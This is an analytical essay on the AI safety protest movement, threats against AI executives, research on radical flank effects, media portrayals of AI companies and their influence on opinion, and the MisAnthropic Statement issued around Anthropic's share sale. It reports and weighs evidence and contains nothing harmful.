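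*הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the jurors did not accept fear of superintelligence as a justification for breaking the law. Their verdict is poor evidence of what the public thinks of the defendant's cause, because a juror can sympathise with her and still find her guilty.

On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Photographs by Hunter (2026) in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* show them carrying banners reading "STOP THE AI RACE" and "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". A month later, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. The occupation ended in arrests, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

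Coxon joined the protest at Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading and a day after critics published a statement condemning the company. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the protesters' worries ranged from a financial bubble to AI companies doing their own research with models they cannot control. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors and said they would release them with a ticket and a court date. Other protesters gathered in New York.

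Fewer people came in November than in July, even though Coxon's warning had reached a very large audience in between. This suggests that very few of the people who read Coxon's posts were ready to join a protest. The drop doesn't prove that the movement was shrinking, because the July march was on a summer Saturday and the November protest was on a cold Thursday in a week of heavy rain.

### Why many people who fear AI stay away

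An afternoon's protest seems a weak response if AI might kill everyone within a few years. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates see in the problem and their openness to drastic measures. Trazzi, who had been frustrated by a short PauseAI protest he attended, told Transformer that people put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

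This argument shows that mild protest may be inadequate, but not that drastic protest works better. Even when the danger is greater, a greater sacrifice is justified only if it reduces that danger.

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think that disruptive protest would lose support. Some of them work inside AI companies or advise governments, and need executives and officials to take them seriously. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects such a movement to adopt crude or unworkable policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, worries that an alliance with other opponents of AI would fill the movement with people who misunderstand the issue. His example is data centres' water use, the subject of the error in Karen Hao's book.

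These are serious concerns, but quiet persuasion that depends on sympathetic officials can also fail when those officials are replaced. Transformer credits insiders with much of the progress on AI policy up to 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded.

A further objection to hunger strikes came from a commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, who argued in 2025 that such a strike has to force a company to act or draw the public's attention. Anthropic was plainly not going to give in, and the commenter thought the strike would reach only people who already agreed, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue. Coxon's resignation a year later showed that the public could become interested very quickly, but the strike, unlike the resignation, had given the public no new information about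 what AI researchers believed.

A reply to *Action is better than inaction; but please stop and think* defended the hunger strikers. Its writer agreed that they should not risk their lives, but did not think they were. The writer argued that the movement needs researchers and policy experts, but that a few people may be better suited to this kind of protest, which may achieve most while it is still rare. This is a fair defence of a short fast under medical supervision, but a much weaker defence of a 40-day fast, which could kill or permanently injure somebody.

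### Threats and violence

In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an activist's alleged threat. Transformer reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned all violence.

A much more serious incident followed in April 2026, when somebody threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and investors, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the defendant's mental health emerged at a hearing in July.

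Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt. Ellis and colleagues also found records of several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The public may blame the protest movement for what one man allegedly did, even though that would be unfair and the great majority of AI activists condemn violence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told Transformer that violence can bring down a whole movement because people come to see all of it as tarnished.

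### Extreme protest and support for the cause

Psychologists have tested how people react to disruptive protest, though mostly for causes other than AI. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments with 3,399 participants in all, by Psyciencia's count. Participants read about either moderate or extreme protests by movements such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The researchers defined extreme protests as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property.

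Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and for the movement's central cause in five of them. Participants tended to see the extreme protests as immoral, and they felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. Even people who shared a movement's politics reacted this way. For example, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

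Activists seem to be poor judges of this effect. The same researchers surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. The activists generally expected such action to increase popular support, so Stop AI's confidence in blockades is weak evidence that they work.

The experiments leave out the main reason for disruptive protest, which is to get noticed. James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that every participant had to read about a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about an orderly march. But the extra attention helps only if the blockade persuades more people than it puts off. To use invented numbers, a march that 50,000 people hear about gains 1,000 supporters if it wins over 2 per cent of them. A blockade that a million people hear about gains 5,000 if it wins over just 0.5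 per cent, but loses 5,000 if it turns the same share against the cause.

The evidence on whether protests lose support for a cause differs between causes. Jarren Nylund and colleagues tested reactions to climate protests on 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider climate movement or for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In the British experiment, reading about extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than reading about moderate ones. For animal rights, Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests could damage support for the cause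 in the short term, though the group's other research suggests that this backlash fades.

### How an unpopular group can help a moderate one

A radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. It can raise that support if people see the moderates as more reasonable by comparison, or lower it if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

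Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. Participants first read about an activist group with either a moderate or a radical goal and either moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks with blood and, in some cases, advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

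| | When the first group used moderate tactics | When the first group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first animal rights group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group | 48.88 | 53.13 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both the moderate group gained a small amount of support, about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

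These results fit together because participants judged the groups by comparison. After reading about blood on delivery trucks, people found a rally with singing and speeches less radical than they otherwise would have. They then identified more with the moderate group and gave it more support, while disliking the radicals. A radical goal without radical tactics did not significantly increase support for the moderate group.

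Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real life, weeks may pass between reports, and people may remember only that some animal rights activists did something unpleasant. A movement's opponents can also link moderate groups to radical ones, which the experiments did not simulate.

A British study avoided some of these problems by following a real protest. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after, as described in its *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.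 Ostarek and colleagues published the results in 2024.

This is more realistic than an online experiment but is weaker evidence of cause and effect. The whole country was exposed to the same news, so there was no comparison group. People who were already warming to environmental groups may have paid more attention to Just Stop Oil. The surveys were only about two weeks apart, too short to show whether the change lasted. The researchers also saw some signs of polarisation.

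### Does the effect carry over to AI?

None of these studies concerned AI, and there are reasons to doubt that a radical flank would help AI safety as much as it may have helped the climate movement. Friends of the Earth is a household name in Britain, and few people would confuse it with Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is much clearer. Someone who sees Stop AI block a door may never have heard of PauseAI, so they cannot think better of it by comparison.

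Opponents of AI regulation are already trying to lump together critics who join blockades and those who don't, as in the "doomer cult" attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. If that message works, a blockade could also harm critics who have never taken part in one.

On the other hand, AI safety has more to gain from attention than climate change does. Polls suggest that many people worry about AI but that voters give it a low priority. A protest that made existing worries more important to people could help even if it persuaded nobody new. But opinions about AI may also be less settled than opinions about climate change, so an unpopular protest could more easily turn people against AI safety.

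The research is least informative about hunger strikes. Hunger strikers block nobody's way and endanger only themselves, so a fast hardly fits the definition of extreme protest in *The activist's dilemma*. People might admire the strikers' sincerity, or they might think the strikers are unwell. Researchers could compare these reactions by showing people reports of a fast, a blockade, a legal march or no protest, and should ask them several weeks later what they think of the protesters, of PauseAI and of a law to slow AI down.

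If AI protests do have a radical flank effect, it may help Dario Amodei rather than PauseAI. Far more people have heard of him, and his plan to pace AI development without stopping it looks moderate beside Stop AI's demands. Reichstadter and his colleagues could therefore make it easier for Congress to pass a law that lets Anthropic keep developing AI.

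## How do books, films and plays portray the companies, and do they change minds?

AI protests have drawn a few hundred people at most, while a film or a best-selling book can reach millions. Several recent works pass moral judgement on AI developers, or on characters who closely resemble them, but their makers disagree about whether to blame a dishonest leader, a group of arrogant rich men, or a race that traps even decent people.

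### Sam Altman as a villain

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* covers the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Andrew Garfield plays Altman and Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever (Young, 2026, *Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer*). The film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and reaches cinemas on Christmas Day, so by early December only festival audiences had seen it.

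In the film *Artificial*, Garfield plays Altman as "a manipulative Bond villain", according to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026). mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) suggests that others found the portrayal more subtle. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama*, thinks the film is about ambition, fear and the desire for control, which would spread the blame beyond one man. Zacharek (2026), in TIME's *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, enjoyed the film enormously but came away with little hope.

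The film nearly lost its release. Amazon MGM Studios dropped it on 19 June, according to Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI's Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (2026). *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops 'Artificial'* notes that Amazon had agreed a large partnership with OpenAI several months earlier, which raises the suspicion that it was protecting a business partner. Young mentions reports of a more ordinary reason, that the film was darker than Amazon expected. The timing alone doesn't show which reason mattered. In The Peoples Movies' *Guadagnino "Unsurprised" At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*, the director says only that such "industrial policies" are not new. The dispute made the film famous before it had a release date.

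Altman is also the subject of the documentary *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Its director could not get an interview with Altman, so he made a digital imitation called Sambot and gradually came to feel responsible for it, according to *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*. Audiences probably learn more from the film about how easily people become attached to AI than about how Altman runs OpenAI.

### Rich men and their circle

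Jesse Armstrong, who created the television series *Succession*, invented his villains for the film *Mountainhead* (2025). Four technology tycoons meet at a mountain house while fake videos, made with AI tools on a social network that one of them owns, set off violence around the world. They watch the news on their phones and discuss taking over governments, and three of them try to murder the fourth. Armstrong satirizes vanity, greed and the belief that wealth makes a person fit to rule.

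Matthew Gasda's play *Doomers*, based on Altman's dismissal, stays closer to real events. One act follows the ousted chief executive and his allies, and the other follows the board. Because the play presents both sides, it is more about a small group of people arguing over a technology that will affect everyone else than about one bad man.

### Decent people in a race

The best-known book of advocacy on the subject is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can be sure what goals a superintelligent one would have. They describe one way such a system might wipe out humanity. The book's British publisher, Penguin, says they blame a race between "companies and countries" and call for an immediate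 halt.

The book entered The New York Times' best-seller lists in its first weeks, at number 7 for combined print and e-book non-fiction and number 8 for hardcover non-fiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Those ranks show that it outsold most of its competitors that week, but not how many people bought or finished it.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is gentler. Roher, a new father, asks experts what kind of world his child will grow up in. The first ones he meets expect superintelligence to have no use for people and to wipe them out, according to Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc*. Some people who work on AI risk tell him they don't expect their children to reach high school, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* reports. Its reviewer most liked that the film starts a conversation without trying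 to settle it.

Rotten Tomatoes' page for *The AI Doc* sums up the reviews as finding the film balanced, but quotes Ty Burr's complaint that it "doesn't go nearly far enough". Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* makes the opposite criticism, that the film absorbs the panic about AI instead of investigating it. Flickering Myth's reviewer hoped that audiences would press for safeguards and hold chief executives to account. That demand is reasonable but vague, and a viewer who agrees with it still won't know which law to support.

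### What each kind of story leads people to demand

Someone who thinks Altman is the problem will want OpenAI to replace him or to have a board strong enough to resist him, while someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares will want a treaty, because even an entirely ethical CEO would face the same competitors.

But blaming the race can excuse everyone in it, as the replaceability argument does. Executives still choose whether to tell the truth about the danger and whether to support laws that would bind them. Their honesty would also matter under a treaty, because inspectors would rely partly on what the companies told them.

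A film about a dishonest executive could therefore help regulation if it made people want independent inspectors, not just a nicer boss. It could also do harm by suggesting that AI is safe when likeable people control it. Film-makers have a practical reason to prefer villains, because a liar is much easier to portray than bad incentives.

### *The Day After* and nuclear weapons

The best evidence on whether such works change minds comes from older films about other disasters. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it, according to *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would win people over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would.

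Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening and found no change in opinions about arms or nuclear war. President Reagan unexpectedly benefited, although the film contradicted his government's reassurances about surviving a nuclear war. Some viewers apparently responded to the horror by rallying behind him.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the broadcast. Researchers had questioned people minutes, days or months later, in classrooms and in national samples, and repeatedly found no effect on which nuclear policies people preferred. Fiske points out that 77 per cent of Americans already supported a freeze by both superpowers, which left little room for an increase. The film also recommended no policy. It did make people think about nuclear war more often and expect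 its aftermath to be worse, but the extra attention faded within several weeks.

Some studies did find smaller effects. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) reported that 63 students felt more negative about nuclear weapons after watching than before. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) compared surveys of the same households taken two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People felt less able to help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to do something about it, especially if they had seen the film.

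Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who had not watched the film but had evidently heard the public argument about it. A simple comparison between viewers and non-viewers will therefore miss any effect a film has through the publicity around it.

An AI film is unlikely to get an audience like that. CNN (2023) describes 1983 as the peak of broadcast television, before cable and streaming divided viewers among hundreds of programmes.

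### *The Day After Tomorrow* and climate change

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and abruptly starts a new ice age. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) surveyed representative samples of Americans a week before its release and again four weeks later, adding extra people who had seen the film to the second survey. Of those who had seen the film, 83 per cent were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not.

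People already interested in the climate may have been more likely to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, which makes it hard to tell whether the film changed their minds. Leiserowitz later reported that viewers were still more worried than non-viewers, and more supportive of climate policy, after he adjusted for demographic and political differences. This makes a real effect more likely, but he could not adjust for differences that the survey did not measure.

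Judging by Leiserowitz's own figures, the film had a modest effect on national opinion, though he concludes that a film can change opinions on a large scale. About 10 per cent of Americans saw it in cinemas, so even if it caused the entire gap of 11 percentage points, it would have raised concern across the country by only about 1 point.

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed the same filmgoers in Norwich before and after a screening, which avoids comparing viewers with people who may differ from them in other ways. It collected 301 complete questionnaires. Only 5 per cent of respondents had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But respondents thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetimes, with the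 average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

The film had apparently made the danger seem both more worrying and more like fiction. One viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Almost 44 per cent said they would try to do more about climate change, but fewer than 3 per cent expected to join an environmental group or lobby the government. When Lowe and colleagues spoke to 11 of the filmgoers a month later, several were preoccupied with everyday life again. A lurid film about killer AI could also make the danger seem more like fiction, especially to people who already suspect that it is.

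Documentaries avoid some of this confusion, but they may mostly reach people who already agree with them. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc* would be "kind of like" *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming. However, Big Think reported that American opinion changed very little in the years after Gore's film. People who were already concerned felt more strongly, while many others kept ignoring the problem.

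### Can a talk or an article change minds about AI?

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on his book. His host, the physicist Greg Kestin, then put counterarguments to him and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

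| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, because an argument most affects people who have not heard it before. But this audience was very unlike the public. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their typical estimate of the risk beforehand was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. They answered again as soon as the event ended, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk.

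Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning what people read. They paid American adults to answer questions about AI before and after reading several articles. Most of the 815 people in the final sample read neutral explanations of the technology, some of which described AI in human terms. Describing it that way made little or no difference. But 97 people read excerpts warning of catastrophe, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially.

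This is the better evidence that a warning about AI can change what people think, at least for an hour. But the readers were paid to read carefully and had to pass a comprehension test. Someone half-watching a film at home may take in much less, and *The Day After* suggests that people can become more afraid without changing which policies they support.

### One powerful viewer

A film might also matter by reaching a single person in power. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the film helped change Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union and made the world safer for a time.

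The diary shows that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed his policy. He kept placing new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the two countries resumed arms talks. By his own later account, he also sped up research into missile defence, which he considered the best hope of preventing a nuclear war. The film's director had wanted to discredit the government's nuclear policy, but Reagan took the horror as a reason to build missile defences. A president frightened by a film about AI might likewise decide that the United States must build superintelligence before China does.

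## Should critics single out the most careful company?

Film-makers have mostly cast OpenAI's Sam Altman as the villain. In November 2026 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners condemned Anthropic instead, although it had earned the best grade in that summer's AI Safety Index. Some members fear Anthropic will help end human life, while at least one wants AI built as fast as possible.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

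*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on Wednesday 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It is three sentences long and makes these accusations:

- Anthropic says that AI able to improve itself might escape human control or give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first".
- It uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".
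- It "is not a safe AI company", and people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

A short introduction explains why only Anthropic is named. Its rivals are racing too, but Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and benefits from that reputation in business and politics.

The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction that Dario Amodei signed. The centre was not entirely plain about its role, a minor but awkward fault in a campaign about misleading branding. It wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the centre had led the statement.

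About 430 people had signed the MisAnthropic Statement by Thursday evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. That is modest for a statement anyone could sign online, since the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter collected more than 1,000 signatures in a day. The statement drew attention mainly because of who signed it.

### What did the signatories agree on?

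The statement's website lists 92 signatories. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, several moral philosophers, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal. Many leading safety campaigners signed, including Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Mikhail Samin, Tyler Johnston and Holly Elmore. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name "Beff Jezos", and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and an advocate of open models.

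These people could agree partly because of how the organisers worded the statement. The organisers opened by reporting that Anthropic warns of disaster, so Verdon could sign the statement without believing the warning. Other phrases fit more than one opinion.

| Phrase | What someone who fears extinction might mean | What an opponent of AI regulation might mean |
|---|---|---|
| "self-serving regulation" | Laws too weak to restrain Anthropic | Laws that burden Anthropic's smaller competitors |
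| "not a safe AI company" | Its models may escape human control | Its control over AI is itself a danger |
| "amass power" | Control of superintelligence | Control of the market and its regulators |

People outside the coalition have argued for some of these readings more openly. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Trump adviser David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Mistral, which makes open models, told Axios that it was risky to have a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

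"Not safe" can also refer to harms that have little to do with superintelligence. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complains that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms. Present harms include criminals using Claude for fraud and chatbots making ordinary mistakes. If Anthropic took Khlaaf's advice, it might move staff from preventing extinction to preventing fraud, which would alarm Soares.

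The signatories seem to agree that a company should not have so much power merely because it trusts itself. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they all feared a company that had persuaded itself it was serving humanity by dominating. People can hold this view whether they put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent or zero. But it doesn't settle what a legislator should do, and the signatories would probably split if they voted on a strict AI law.

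### How accurate are the charges?

The charge that Anthropic is racing has good support. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists evidence that the company was already pitching a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" to investors in 2023. According to the same list, Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, and the testing group METR found that the pace of the company's AI development had nearly doubled.

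The word "quietly" is less fair. The Center for AI Safety's example of a weakened pledge was Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause, but the company announced and explained that decision. "Quietly" fits the two smaller promises that Anthropic removed in 2024 without recording the change.

The claim that Anthropic uses its safety reputation to attract investors is only partly right. The founders emphasised their mission in their letter to shareholders. But Mowshowitz, who read the whole share prospectus, thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. He found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic was telling the public that it was unusually careful while telling investors that this care would not cost them much. That inconsistency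 would be a more serious complaint than the one in the statement.

### The best grade and the harshest criticism

Anthropic looks like an odd target, given its results in the AI Safety Index. It came first in five of the six domains, and OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The Future of Life Institute publishes the index, yet two of its leaders, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement. Tegmark also called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement.

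Anthropic can be the best of nine companies and still be unsafe. It received only a C+ overall in the index, and a D+ for existential safety. Tegmark's remark is harder to defend, because "most guilty" is a comparison. He limited it to recursive self-improvement, which the index does not grade separately, so his remark doesn't strictly contradict the ranking. But to show that Anthropic is the worst offender, he would need similar evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

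Outsiders have less of that evidence about other developers, partly because Anthropic has disclosed more. Most of the institute's list comes from Anthropic's own publications, its share prospectus, an employee's public post and METR's report, for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. Only the 2023 investor presentation and the draft bill in Congress were leaked.

### The case for criticising Anthropic by name

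Anthropic's reputation is part of how it competes. If only one manufacturer advertised its cigarettes as healthy, a health campaigner would reasonably target the advertisement, even if those cigarettes contained slightly less tar, because it might persuade people to smoke who otherwise wouldn't. Researchers who would refuse to build more powerful models at OpenAI build them at Anthropic because they think it is different. If they are wrong, Anthropic's reputation is drawing talent into the race.

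Anthropic's influence is another reason to single it out. Amodei says rivals copy its good practices, so if he is right, they may copy its bad ones too. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the Center for AI Safety warned in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. A careless decision by Mistral, which came last in the index, is much less likely to set a standard for the industry.

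Critics may also need to counter pressure from people who want less regulation, because a company that hears complaints only from them will probably drift towards their position. After Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), in which he stressed how strongly he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about AI's benefits.

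In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) judges Anthropic by its own leaders' beliefs. He says he isn't sure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. He complains that when a CNN interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei began talking about whether Jacob Coxon had meant to criticise Anthropic in particular. By Soares's standard, a less careful company whose leaders think AI is harmless might be less hypocritical than Anthropic, though more dangerous.

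### The case against

The main objection is that companies will learn not to make promises. Suppose one company makes ten safety promises and keeps eight, while its rival makes two and keeps both. A critic who counts only broken promises will condemn the more careful company, and the next start-up will promise as little as possible. Critics can avoid this by also counting a missing promise as a failure, as the index does when it marks down companies without a safety framework.

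*The MisAnthropic Statement* does not do that. It refers to Anthropic's "rivals" in the introduction, but the text that people signed names no other company. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received an F, and nobody organised a similar statement when its parent company, SpaceX, sold shares. (Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who has since left, signed the statement against Anthropic. He had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so his concern was not new.)

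Another objection is that safety researchers gave useful material to people who oppose AI safety laws. An industry lobbyist can now tell a senator that even Hendrycks and Tegmark accuse Anthropic of seeking "self-serving regulation". The lobbyist can leave out that Aguirre wants Anthropic to push for binding laws and that, according to Constantin, a separate announcement from the Center for AI Safety accused the company of trying to weaken safety bills. The Center's accusation was much clearer than the one in the statement. Accelerationists might not have signed it, but it would have been harder to misuse.

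Opponents of regulation were already attacking independent testing by linking it to Anthropic. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published two months earlier, called METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and compared safety testers to social media censors. Some people also claim that warnings about AI are merely a way for companies to capture their regulators. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) replies that academics with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The safety campaigners who signed the statement presumably agree with Alexander, but some of their new allies don't.

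Critics could have built a broad coalition without singling out one company. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is about AI in general and has the backing of trade unions, Christian organisations, progressive Democrats, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. But company leaders can sign general declarations and carry on as before, as they did in 2023.

### When does it matter who is best?

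Whether to compare Anthropic with its rivals depends on the decision being made. A hospital that has decided to buy an AI system can sensibly ask which company is the most careful. It would make nobody safer if, after reading the statement, it cancelled its contract with Anthropic and bought from xAI.

A legislature can restrict every company at once, so it should ask whether any of them is safe enough. A regulator shouldn't excuse a leaking nuclear power station just because others leak more. A researcher who could work outside the industry, or an investor who could buy shares in something else, should also ask whether a company is safe enough, not only whether it is better than OpenAI.

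Mowshowitz makes both judgements when he writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A statement with both judgements would have been fairer to Anthropic and more useful to readers. It would also have been less dramatic, and the organisers might have struggled to get accelerationists to sign a text implying that the other companies need stronger rules.

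Amodei does not object to criticism as such. In October he told Nathan Calvin of Encode that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". His race-to-the-top defence answers the complaint that Anthropic is no better than its rivals, but it doesn't show that a good example is enough to make AI safe.

### Did the statement affect the share sale?

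The statement did not visibly deter investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering ever. A month earlier, Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* had mentioned a possible valuation of $2 trillion, but no evidence links the lower figure to the statement. The statement came out on the day Anthropic planned to set its share price, probably too late to change many large investors' minds.

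Public officials had begun to press Anthropic well before that. In mid-October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, asked the company to postpone the sale until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and speed. Levine helps oversee public pension funds, which are large investors. Within days Anthropic was talking to him, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but the sale still went ahead.

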